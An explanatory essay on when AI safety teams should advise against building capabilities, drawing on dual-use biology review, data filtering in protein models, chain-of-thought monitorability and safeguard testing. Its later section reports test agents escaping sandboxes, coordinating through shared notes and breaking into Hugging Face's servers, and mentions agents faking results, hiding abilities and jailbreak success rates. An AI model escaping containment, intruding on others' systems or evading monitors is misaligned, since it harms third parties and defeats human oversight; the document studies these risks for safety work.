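# When an AI safety team should recommend not building a capability

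## What it means to recommend against building

Companies that develop advanced AI employ safety teams to assess what a new system could do and what harm might follow. Most of their work concerns systems the company has already built or decided to build. They test a model, train it to refuse dangerous requests and monitor how people use it. Sometimes a team also considers whether the company should create a given capability at all. A capability here is something an AI system can do, or a property of its design, that a developer can choose to create, strengthen or leave out.

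Suppose the biology group at such a company asks to train a model on the proteins of every known virus. The model could help vaccine researchers predict how mutations change what a viral protein can do. The same predictions could help someone design a more dangerous virus, so the capability is dual use, meaning that people can use it for benefit or for serious harm. The model would do most of its learning in pretraining, the long first stage of training, in which it fills in missing pieces of an enormous body of data. Pretraining stores the results in the model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model or retrain it.

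The safety team can give at least five answers. It can advise the company not to build, which means leaving viral proteins out of the data and starting no virus project. It can advise a hold, a temporary stop until the company meets stated conditions, such as showing that outsiders cannot steal the weights. It can also ask for a narrower model. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) sorted viral proteins into nested groups, from all viruses down to influenza A, and a company could choose which of these groups to exclude. It might keep proteins from viruses that infect bacteria and exclude those from viruses that infect people, though the vaccine researchers would then lose most of what they asked for.

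The team can also accept the full model for internal use only. This keeps the model from the public, but it could still be stolen or misbehave, so OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats internal deployment as a stage with its own testing and monitoring. Or the team can agree to a release with safeguards. These reduce harm from a capability that already exists, and include refusal training, access checks, monitoring and security.

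Declining to build a capability differs in kind from releasing it with safeguards, because a released model still has the dangerous ability and protection depends on each safeguard continuing to work. Maiwald and colleagues distinguish between limiting access to a capability, removing it after pretraining and preventing it from developing. Removal tends to be shallow, and a few hundred steps of fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) can restore the ability at negligible cost. If the company never created the ability, thieves can't steal it from the company's systems and users can't unlock it there.

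A safeguard gives up some convenience and some legitimate uses, while declining to build gives up the whole benefit. That loss is also hard to see, because nobody can point to a vaccine that was never designed. But a company that declines this year can still build next year, whereas one that publishes open weights, which anyone can download, cannot get them back.

A hold differs from a recommendation against building only if the team can name conditions that the company could realistically meet. If the team can't, it is recommending against building and would do better to argue for that openly.

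The team's answer is usually advice, and executives decide. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's public rules for dangerous capabilities, an internal advisory group makes recommendations that leadership can approve or reject. After reviewing a model's safeguards, the group can recommend deployment, ask for more evaluation, or propose stronger safeguards or different conditions of deployment. Advising the company never to create the capability is not a listed option. The nearest equivalent is a hold on development at OpenAI's highest capability threshold. A threshold is a level of ability, written down in advance, at which a developer says it will add safeguards or stop. At the highest one, OpenAI undertakes to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework. Under the 2025 version,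 an adviser who thinks the company should not build something at all has to raise the matter outside the listed options, preferably well before the safeguards review.

### Four kinds of capability

A recommendation not to build a capability is clear only if someone can say which work should stop, and that depends on where the capability comes from.

The easiest case is a dedicated product feature, such as an app that names a stranger from a photograph. The software turns the face into a list of numbers, compares it with a database of named faces, and returns the closest match. To decline, the company does not assemble the database, write the search or put the button in the app. Each of these is a distinct piece of engineering with a budget and a schedule, and the rest of the product can go ahead without them. It is still worth checking whether a general model that interprets images learned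 some well-known faces during pretraining, because cancelling the feature would then leave part of the ability in place. Only refusal training would keep such a model from naming people, and that is a safeguard on an ability the model already has.

The ability to find software flaws is much harder to decline to build, because it can emerge from general training. This is mainly a concern with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not explicitly train that model to find and exploit flaws. The ability followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision. In one experiment, models tried to write attacks based on known flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, succeeded twice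 in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks. The improvements that made the model better at exploiting flaws also made it better at patching them, so the same skill can be used for attack or defense.

After pretraining, developers train models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever earned a good score. If some of those tasks reward breaking into computers, a safety team can recommend dropping them. But Anthropic's experience suggests that the model would gain the skill anyway with the next general improvement in programming. Preventing that would mean giving up the whole training run and everything else the new model would have been good for. For emergent skills, the realistic recommendation is therefore often a hold on the whole model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical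 capabilities* (2026) describes one such hold, a two-week pause in reinforcement learning.

The virus model from the opening example depends on particular training data, so the team has specific data it can leave out. Maiwald and colleagues measured the effect of doing this by pretraining a family of protein models with and without viral proteins. The models ranged from 8 million to 3 billion parameters (also called weights). In one test, each model predicted how mutations affect a protein and was scored on how well its predicted ranking agreed with laboratory measurements, where 1 is perfect agreement.

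| Proteins in the test | Gain from smallest to largest model, viral data included | The same gain, viral data left out |
|---|---|---|
| Viral | 0.196 | 0.071 |
| Non-viral | 0.232 | 0.231 |

Leaving the viruses out thus removed much of the larger models' progress on viral proteins and almost none of their progress elsewhere. That is close to what a safety team would hope for, but the loss was uneven across virus families. Most of it came from the retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and this was the only family in which the researchers could be confident of any loss. In the family that includes influenza, the score fell by only 0.018 over nine tests. A team that recommends leaving out a category of data should therefore ask for measurements on the specific organisms that worry it.

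Leaving data out of training also works only until someone puts it back. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on the missing proteins, the lost performance returned for no more than about $80 in rented computing time, even for the largest model. Fine-tuning can also undo filtering in language models. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a filter that removes documents related to biological threats before pretraining, and Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone with a suitable dataset and the knowledge to use it could reverse the effect in a 6.9-billion-parameter model for under $100. If the weights are open, leaving the data out makes the capability harder for an attacker to get but does not stop a determined one. If the company keeps the weights private and does not let customers fine-tune on such material, outsiders have no easy way to undo the omission. For this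 kind of capability, the team therefore needs to stop both the use of the data and any release that would let others supply it.

The last kind is a design property, and the leading example is reasoning that people cannot read. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. A person or a second program can check this text, called the chain of thought, for signs that the model intends something harmful. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a paper with contributors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, explains why the text is informative. Nearly all frontier models use a design called the transformer, which passes information through a stack of layers in one direction. To carry an intermediate result from a late layer back to an early one, the model has to write it down and read it again, so any sufficiently long chain of steps must pass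 through the text. People can usually understand that text because models learn from human writing in pretraining and tend to use words as people do, although the transformer design alone does not guarantee this.

Other designs use latent reasoning, which feeds the model's internal numbers straight back into it without turning them into words. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, found no confirmed case of it in a frontier model, but they point out that dropping the written step could make models faster and more capable, which gives competing developers a reason to try it. A safety team that wanted to prevent unreadable reasoning would have to object to the architecture before pretraining. Korbak and colleagues similarly suggest that developers might consider whether to proceed with a new architecture that lacks readable reasoning,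 and say they should record the decision publicly if they deploy the model.

Korbak and colleagues warn that ordinary training choices, as well as architecture, can make a model's reasoning harder to read. Rewarding a model for reasoning that looks inoffensive may teach it to write inoffensive reasoning while behaving as before, and much more reinforcement learning could let the text drift away from normal English. So a team may also need to stop certain ways of scoring the model, and it needs to say how much loss of readability is unacceptable. When OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, it disclosed a substantial decrease in how well people could monitor the model's reasoning, as Davies and Bearman recount. The model still wrote a chain of thought, so a rule against removing written reasoning would not have covered the change.

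Some evidence suggests that unreadable reasoning is less of a problem for monitoring than it seems. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) compares models that reason in words with models that reason in internal numbers, known as latent reasoning, using tools that inspect those numbers or translate them into text. Latent reasoning was not always harder to monitor; the result depended on the task and the monitor. But the tasks were mathematics and question answering, which are quite different from a capable model trying to hide a theft of data. The result supports testing a proposed architecture before rejecting it, but only weakly supports approving one.

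### Collingridge's timing problem

All of these recommendations have to come early, when the evidence for them is thin. The British scholar David Collingridge described this difficulty in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early on, people can still control a technology, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* quotes him on what happens later: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that many effects become visible only once people deploy a technology widely and build their work and institutions around it.

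The problem affects the four kinds of capability differently. A company can largely foresee what an app that names strangers would do, because naming strangers is its purpose. With viral data, the developer at least knows what it is putting into the model. The problem is worst for emergent skills. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, and a month later Carlini and colleagues described a model for which this was no longer true. A safety team judging the new model by its predecessor would have had little basis for objecting. An architecture raises a different difficulty, since the company may build later models and tools on top of it, and each of these makes it harder to change course.

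*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) identifies assumptions about time, knowledge and power behind Collingridge's account, and questions whether they still fit how science and technology develop. The assumption about time does seem doubtful for AI, because Collingridge pictured control becoming gradually harder, whereas a developer that publishes open weights loses control of them within hours.

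He did not think the dilemma left people helpless. Genus and Stirling report that his remedies include keeping options open and preferring decisions that people can correct later. Of the possible recommendations, a hold and leaving data out both do well by that standard, because the company can reverse them. Publishing weights does badly, however good the forecast looks. Genus and Stirling also conclude from his work that people who know enough about similar decisions can avoid large mistakes without detailed knowledge of the technology in front of them. Biologists have faced similar decisions for years over experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous.

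## Criteria borrowed from dual-use research review

Dual-use research review has two steps. The first screens proposals for the few experiments that could do serious harm, through an accident or misuse of the results. In the second, a panel weighs each experiment's risks against its benefits and recommends that the work go ahead, go ahead with changes, or not happen. Most biology never reaches the panel, so the panel has time for the cases that need it.

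A safety team at an AI company can't study every feature and training run in depth, and when it objects to one, it needs reasons that executives can check. Biologists have written down such reasons and applied them to real projects. Much of this work happened in the United States, where the government funds a lot of the research and can withhold that funding.

### Deciding what needs a review

Screening in the United States owes much to a 2004 report from the National Research Council, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*. People usually call it the Fink report, after the geneticist Gerald Fink, who chaired the committee. It lists seven kinds of experiment that experts should discuss before anyone carries them out or publishes them in full. These are experiments that would:

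- show how to make a vaccine ineffective
- make a microbe resistant to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs
- make a pathogen more harmful, or a harmless microbe harmful
- make a pathogen spread more easily
- change which species a pathogen can infect
- help a pathogen escape diagnosis or detection
- help someone turn a microbe or toxin into a weapon

Each item describes an outcome, whatever organism the researcher starts from. US policy later combined outcomes with lists of dangerous organisms. The White House's May 2024 policy put two categories of research under one procedure, as the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* explains. Category 1 was "dual-use research of concern", meaning work with listed microbes and toxins whose results someone could misuse with little further effort. Category 2 was research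 that could give a pathogen greater pandemic potential, whatever the starting organism.

An AI company could write its own list of outcomes, such as letting an untrained person do something dangerous that now takes an expert, running an attack without human direction, or making a model's behavior harder for people to check. It could instead screen by something easy to measure, such as model size, but a rule based on size could easily miss the protein models that Maiwald and colleagues trained, which were small by current standards.

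The 2024 policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), which gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The order also suspended federally funded work that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes a microbe or toxin more dangerous. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, explained in its *Implementation Update* (2025) how it would terminate or suspend such projects.

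The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaces the 2024 policy and the earlier guidance on pandemic pathogens. It is dated July 20, more than ten months after it was due. The new policy bars federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the result could also do serious damage to society. The outcomes overlap heavily with the Fink report's list.

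Research that only might lead to one of these outcomes goes to a new independent review body, which checks that the project does not fall under the ban. Applicants must submit a plan for avoiding the dangerous experiment altogether, rather than for doing it safely.

In practice, the suspension was still in place this autumn. NIH's late-July notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), kept flagged projects paused until the agency issued its own requirements, which were due in mid-November. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes that includes notices up to November 16, still describes those projects as paused.

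The new policy does not prohibit purely computational research, including building AI models and using them to design new biological agents, unless a foreign country or organization of concern is involved. It applies once someone proposes to make a designed agent in a laboratory. The virus model from the opening example would therefore need no review, and the company's own safety team might be the only people to ask whether to build it.

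Two rules in the U.S. government's policy on dual-use research would help an AI safety team. The policy defines a potential outcome as one that relevant experts would expect with "a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. A team can use this standard when colleagues object that it can't prove the danger. The policy also requires researchers to keep screening after work starts. If they find that a project meets the definition of dangerous research, they must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. AI developers need a rule like this even more than biologists do, because a model can acquire a skill that nobody planned.

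### Eight criteria for weighing a project

The fullest set of questions for the weighing step comes from the US Department of Health and Human Services' *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017). It dealt with enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, microbes that someone has made more transmissible or more harmful and that could probably spread widely and cause serious illness in people. The criteria no longer decide what the government funds, but a safety team can still use them.

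| What HHS required | The question for an AI capability |
|---|---|
| Independent experts find the research scientifically sound. | Do people outside the project agree that the work would deliver the benefit its backers promise? |
| The pathogen is a credible source of a future human pandemic. | Is this a danger that defenders will realistically face and need to study? |
| The potential benefits to society justify the potential risks. | Do the benefits to society, leaving aside the company's revenue, justify the risks? |
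| No feasible and equally effective method would answer the same question with less risk. | Could a narrower model, another design or a method without AI give the same benefit more safely? |
| The researchers and their institution have shown that they can work safely and respond to accidents and security breaches. | Has the company shown that it can protect the weights, control the model and react quickly when something fails? |
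| The researchers will communicate the results responsibly, so that people can benefit from them. | Can the company share what it learns without handing over the dangerous ability? |
| The form of funding allows oversight for as long as the research lasts. | Can someone outside the project attach conditions to its budget and stop it halfway? |
| The research is ethically justifiable. | Could the company defend the decision to the people who would bear the risk? |

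A project had to meet all eight criteria. If it failed one, the reviewers were to recommend against funding, so a large expected benefit could not make up for poor security. The same rule would also suit an AI safety team, because it is easier to show that a project fails one stated requirement than to win an argument about whether the whole project is worthwhile.

Some of the criteria don't carry over well. Scientific soundness requires a defined question and a method for answering it. A request for an app or a protein model can meet that standard, but the developer of a frontier model often doesn't know what the finished system will be able to do. Reviewers of the training plan for Mythos Preview would have found no proposal to build a system that attacks browsers.

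The requirement about credible pandemics rests on the idea that the virus might emerge naturally anyway, so scientists should prepare for it. Studying a virus in a laboratory doesn't make it emerge naturally any sooner, but AI developers watch one another, and a company that builds a capability in order to study it may lead others to develop it sooner.

Weighing benefits against risks is hard in any field, and HHS gave no scale for doing it. General-purpose AI models make it harder because they combine thousands of useful abilities with a few dangerous ones, so almost any single danger looks small beside the total benefit. The safety team should therefore ask what people would lose if the company left out only that one capability. An emergent skill may be impossible to separate from the others, in which case the comparison has to cover the whole model.

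The institution's safety record is the easiest criterion to transfer, since a company can test its own security and rehearse its response to a failure. But it can switch off only the copies it controls. Responsible communication is harder to transfer. A biologist can publish a finding and hold back the method, whereas an AI company usually makes money by letting customers use the capability itself.

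HHS could also enforce its conditions because it controlled the money. A company that funds its own research has no outside sponsor to do this. The closest equivalent is probably the computing budget, if executives release it in stages and someone other than the project's leader approves each stage.

The ethical criterion lists several values, including justice, scientific freedom and avoiding harm, but offers no way to rank them. HHS relied on a panel that included experts in law, ethics, security and public health to make that judgment. Inside a company, the reviewers and applicants have the same employer, and rewording the criterion will not make the reviewers independent.

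### Looking for a safer way to get the same benefit

The requirement that no equally effective and less risky method exists is the most useful of the eight for a team that wants to recommend against building something, because it lets the team accept that the goal is good and still object to the means. But whether a project meets the requirement depends heavily on how someone words the goal.

In 2018, HHS reviewers considered whether a safer method would work equally well for two projects on how bird flu viruses come to spread through the air or between mammals. They found none, according to ASPR's *Research Reviews*, a record kept by the HHS office for emergency preparedness. That is plausible if the goal is to learn which changes let a particular virus spread, but if the goal is to be better prepared for a flu pandemic, there are many other ways to spend the money, such as monitoring farms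 or developing vaccines that work against many strains. Applicants naturally prefer to state the goal narrowly, so a safety team should ask what the capability is ultimately for and look for alternatives that serve that purpose.

Read literally, the phrase "equally efficacious" also rules out safer methods that are almost as effective. A method that delivers nine-tenths of the benefit with a hundredth of the risk would not count as an alternative, so the dangerous method would pass. Likewise, if a model that reasons in internal numbers people can't read is slightly faster than one that writes out its thoughts, the readable design is not an equal substitute. The team should ask for an alternative that is good enough and say how much benefit would be lost by choosing it.

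For the virus model, the team might suggest training only on the virus family that the vaccine researchers study, or measuring the effects of particular mutations in a laboratory. Older software may be enough for some of the work. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison pointed out that methods without AI can still perform about as well as AI methods on certain tasks, including predicting the traits of viruses.

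Maiwald and colleagues found, however, that leaving out viral data barely lowered the model's score on the virus family that includes influenza. An influenza researcher might therefore do almost as well with the filtered model, but so would the attacker, at least on that task. The filtered model may then not be the safer alternative that the test requires. When a supposedly safer version is almost as useful to legitimate users, the team needs to check that it really removes the danger.

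Testing whether a safer alternative exists is least useful for emergent skills. Nobody has shown how to build a model that is excellent at programming but bad at finding security flaws, so a developer can truthfully say that it has no safer alternative. The project can still fail the separate criterion that its benefit must justify its risk.

### How the reviews worked in practice

In 2011 two research groups submitted papers on altered H5N1 bird flu viruses that could pass through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for human flu. Ron Fouchier led the group in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka the one in the United States. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended withholding the details of the mutations. A World Health Organization panel favored full publication because of its value to public health. Both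 papers appeared in 2012, after a delay of some months.

Michael Imperiale, a founding member of the advisory board, told the National Academies workshop that the journals, the authors and NIH had not followed the board's initial advice. He also thought the publication stage was "way too late in the process" for that advice. By then the viruses existed, and the board could affect only who learned how to make them. An AI safety team that first sees a model shortly before release is in a similar position.

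The government then began to step in earlier. In 2012 it issued a policy on overseeing dual-use research of concern, and in February 2013 HHS adopted a framework for deciding whether to fund experiments that could make H5N1 spread through the air between mammals. In October 2014 the government paused funding for certain gain-of-function experiments until HHS adopted its eight criteria in December 2017. This was a hold in the sense used here, because the work could resume once a review procedure existed and had approved it. The hold lasted longer for the two bird flu projects. They had won funding in 2013, and when the pause began NIH redirected their money to other research within the same grants. HHS reviewed them in 2018, and the funds for the original experiments became available in 2019.

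According to ASPR, only four projects went through this review while the 2017 framework was in force. The reviewers accepted the two bird flu projects with changes intended to raise the benefits and lower the risks. They refused the pathogen-enhancing parts of the other two. NIH had referred one of these, a network of influenza research centers, in 2019, and funded the rest of the network's work. NIH referred the other in 2024 and funded no part of it.

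The panel did refuse some work, and in 2019 it removed the dangerous part of a project and let the rest continue. HHS does not publish proposals it declines to fund, so outsiders can't tell which criteria the two projects failed or how the reviewers reasoned. A company could at least give its next safety team some precedents by keeping a private record of its refusals and the reasons for them.

The magazine Reason (2025) complained that the panel saw only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them proceed without modification. The official record contradicts the second claim, since none of the four experiments the panel reviewed went ahead as proposed. The first is a fair complaint. The agency that wanted to fund a project also decided whether to refer it, and four referrals in seven years could mean either that such research is rare or that the agency rarely looked for it.

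The 2026 policy tries to fix this by requiring researchers to state in writing whether their proposal could be dangerous and allowing the independent body to audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year. AI companies could easily do the same by having the safety team examine a random sample of projects whose leaders said they needed no review.

Many scientists think the government now restricts too much research. The American Society for Microbiology said the 2026 policy defines the prohibited research so broadly that it will weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, says in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research that could prevent disease. In *Executive Order on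 Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that also works on biological dangers, welcomes some measures in the order behind the policy but warns that the order threatens research needed for pandemic preparedness.

Segal argues for safeguards over declining to build, and his case is strongest where the research produces something people need and can't get otherwise. His case would be easier to judge if the government had published its reasoning about particular experiments. A broad ban is simple to apply but gives up the case-by-case comparison the 2017 criteria required.

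### Mirror bacteria

Biologists have also argued against creating an organism that nobody could yet make. Many molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand, and life on Earth consistently uses one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should create one unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe.

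Immune systems recognize microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect or destroy a mirror bacterium. The viruses and other microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might not control it either. If the organism could feed itself outside a laboratory, it could spread through people, animals and plants, with no obvious way to remove it. The group did not think built-in containment would make the risk acceptable. Some of its members, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working toward a mirror cell.

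Skeptics replied that the danger was speculative. Mirror bacteria were probably at least a decade away and might not find enough usable food. Some also worried that restrictions would spread to mirror molecules, which are promising medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. The scientists behind the call had tried to prevent this by objecting only to whole organisms and to research aimed at creating them.

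In July 2026 the U.S. government classified the creation of mirror organisms as a way of making a biological agent more harmful, so federal money can't fund it. The policy does not bind privately funded laboratories, and officials acknowledge that a complete ban would need legislation.

The safer-method test works unusually well for mirror bacteria. Chemists can make mirror molecules without making a mirror organism, so most of the expected medical benefit is available without building one. Collingridge's dilemma still applied because the evidence was thin, but the early timing made control easy, since no company sold mirror bacteria and few careers depended on them.

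The AI capability most like mirror bacteria is probably reasoning that people can't read, which Davies and Bearman had not found in any frontier model. The comparison is imperfect because a faster AI model, unlike a mirror bacterium, would make money immediately.

### Attempts to apply the criteria to AI

The most sweeping proposal is to treat research on powerful language models as dual-use research of concern. Its supporters adapt the seven categories from biology to generative AI and conclude that the research qualifies. They don't want to ban the research, but they hope the label will make developers and politicians take the risks seriously and help divide responsibility among those who build, adapt and use a model. They accept that strict rules could hinder open research and make life harder for less established scientists.

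Treating every powerful language model as "of concern" may be useful for public debate, but it does little to help a safety team with screening, because the team still has to decide which of its company's many projects to examine.

Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues take a more selective approach in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*. They give an example of an AI capability for each established category of dual-use research. When they wrote, only one of these capabilities, designing virus variants that can evade immunity, had been fully achieved and tested. They recommend judging a model by what it enables people to do rather than by a list of dangerous pathogens, which will miss new threats and can give a false sense of security. They would also start with capabilities that could contribute to a pandemic, because a disease that spreads can do far more damage than a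 toxin.

That gives a team a reasonable order of priorities. But Pannu and colleagues propose evaluating models after they are built and before they are deployed. To use their categories to decide whether to build a model, the team would have to apply them to the training plan and predict the result. This is feasible for a model trained on a chosen set of proteins, but much less so for a general model.

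Software could help with the screening, but the evidence so far suggests it would need close supervision. *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, 2026) began with 52,713 papers from bioRxiv, a website where biologists share work before journal review. A keyword filter reduced these to 2,361, and the language model GPT-4.1 scored the titles and abstracts of the most recent 1,000. It scored each paper from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria, most of them based on US policy. The study flagged any paper whose average over three runs reached 3 on at least one criterion.

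| Type of criterion | Papers flagged, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Dual-use research of concern | 114 (11.4%) |
| Pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential | 142 (14.2%) |
| Sensitive practical detail, such as production methods | 53 (5.3%) |
| At least one of the above | 232 (23.2%) |

These rates apply only to papers that passed the keyword filter, which had already discarded more than 95% of the collection, so they do not mean that nearly a quarter of biology is dangerous. If the rest of the filtered group resembled the sample, the method would flag about 550 papers, or roughly 1% of the original collection, which a panel of experts could perhaps manage. The scores were not very consistent. Statisticians often look for an agreement score of at least 0.8 before relying on ratings like these, and GPT-4.1 fell short on all 17 criteria when it rated the same papers again. Sharma and colleagues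 also did not have a large group of human experts check the results. They suggest using the method to choose which documents to leave out of a model's training data, where a missed paper could matter more than a false alarm.

Human reviewers also disagree about what is safe to publish. James Diggans of the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience told the National Academies workshop about a report on whether AI-designed proteins could evade the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Reviewers' opinions varied widely with their tolerance for risk, and the most cautious tended to have the most influence because the authors kept removing material until everyone was satisfied. EvolutionaryScale, a company that makes protein models, asked its reviewers to concentrate on concrete, immediate risks, and they reached agreement more easily.

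EvolutionaryScale's method produces quicker decisions, but it favors dangers that people can already describe in detail. Reviewers using it in 2024 would have underrated the danger of a mirror bacterium. For a capability that would be hard to reverse, the team should also ask reviewers about more remote possibilities and have them estimate how likely each one is, so that the most worried person doesn't decide alone.

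OpenAI has put a screening step into its own rules. Its 2025 framework uses five tests to choose which risks the company will track most closely:

- **Plausible:** someone can describe how the capability would lead to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** the company can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
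- **Net new:** people could not already cause this harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools available in about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the harm at once, or would have no feasible way to repair it.

Three areas met the criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI puts several other risks in a lower category for further study, including models that hide their abilities during tests and models that undermine their safeguards.

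Some of these tests would serve a safety team well. A team that compares a capability with the tools of 2021 will still count its danger even if another company released something similar last month. The test for irreparable harm reflects Collingridge's preference for decisions that people can correct.

The measurability test is harder to defend as a guide to what to build. Dangers are hardest to measure at the start, when a team would give up the least by not building. Unreadable reasoning might also fail the test, because it harms people only indirectly, by making other dangers harder to notice. It would fit better in the lower category.

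OpenAI requires a risk to pass all five tests, much as HHS required a project to meet all eight criteria. But a biologist whose project failed one criterion lost the funding, whereas an AI risk that fails one test receives less attention, and the work that creates it can continue. HHS reviewers also had to consider what benefit the work would bring and whether a safer method could provide it. OpenAI's tests cover neither question, so a company can use them to decide which dangers to watch, but a safety team that wants to recommend against building a capability would have to add both questions itself.

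## Whether safeguards added later would be enough

A company can often build something dangerous and then control how people use it. If the controls work, refusing to build gives up the whole benefit for little extra safety. A safety team that recommends against building therefore has to show that safeguards would fall short. Four questions help it do so:

- Can the capability do harm before the company releases anything?
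- If someone steals the weights, or the company publishes them, does anything still contain the capability?
- Can anyone verify that the safeguard works?
- Can the company undo the release?

One bad answer isn't enough reason to recommend against building a capability, because the company may be able to fix the problem. If a model is dangerous to test, pausing while engineers secure the test environment may be enough. The case against building is strongest when the possible harm is severe and nobody can explain how the problem could be fixed.

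### Harm before release

Companies design most safeguards for the day customers get access. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked another company while OpenAI was still testing them.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was measuring how well several models could exploit software flaws. The models ran as agents, meaning they could take many steps toward a goal without a person directing each one. OpenAI had confined them to isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks may have had no solution. Agents that got stuck found a way onto the internet, left notes for one another on a shared internal system and looked for the answers elsewhere.

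That search led them into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they obtained a limited amount of private data. Nobody had told them to attack anyone. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the attack. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents that had used the shared notes within a week.

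OpenAI had warnings before its agents got into Hugging Face's servers on July 11. One of its teams saw an agent reach the internet in late May. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and the staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19, three days after Hugging Face had announced the attack, and linked the two the next day.

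Developers want to see what a dangerous model can do at full strength, so OpenAI ran these tests with fewer safeguards than its customers get. When it later added the instructions and software from the public ChatGPT product, the models' tendency to attack surrounding systems fell, in some cases by a hundredfold or more. OpenAI also found that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach.

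These results favor better safeguards during development over declining to build the capability. But OpenAI had already improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, and it accepts that the next incident may look different.

Other developers have had similar trouble. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Anthropic found in its own records that Claude models had broken into three organizations from supposedly sealed test environments, beginning as early as April. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers escaped tests, faked results or acted against their users' intentions. Many of these were presumably much less serious than a break-in.

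The Center for AI Safety expects computer security to take years to catch up with what models can do. OpenAI, which paused some training after the incident, is trying to close the gap sooner. It now monitors the reasoning of its stronger models whenever they use tools in training or evaluation. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the new controls add about 20% to the computing needed for parts of training.

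A safety team could reasonably accept a project that funds such controls from the start and oppose one that leaves them until release. It shouldn't count on a regulator to notice the difference. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the unreleased model that did most of the damage.

### Theft, publication and withdrawal

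Request classifiers, usage monitoring and account bans run on the company's computers, so they don't restrict a thief who copies the weights and runs the model elsewhere. Refusal training is part of the weights, but the thief can undo it with a little fine-tuning.

A company that calls a model safe because of its safeguards is also relying on nobody stealing it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company encrypts saved copies of the model and restricts who can reach them. These measures make theft less likely but don't limit what a thief could do with the model. The team should ask how much harm the model could do without its safeguards, and how confident the security staff are that they could keep it from the attackers who would want it most.

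Undoing a release is easy only if the model runs on the company's servers, where engineers can patch it or switch it off. Even then, the company can't take back what users have already got from it. If an app identifies a stranger for a stalker, closing the app a week later doesn't help the victim. Revealing a browser flaw does less permanent harm because the browser's maker can issue a fix, although people who don't update stay exposed. A published design for a more dangerous biological virus has no comparable fix.

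### Checking that a safeguard works

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, which use prompts written to get around a model's refusal training. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%.

The improvement is large, but an attacker can try more than once. Suppose each attempt has an 8.5% chance of success and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of twenty succeeds is then

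1 − 0.915²⁰ ≈ 0.83

or about 83%. At Sol's rate, five attempts would already give a 93% chance. To keep the chance below 5% over twenty attempts, a model would have to refuse about 99.75% of such requests.

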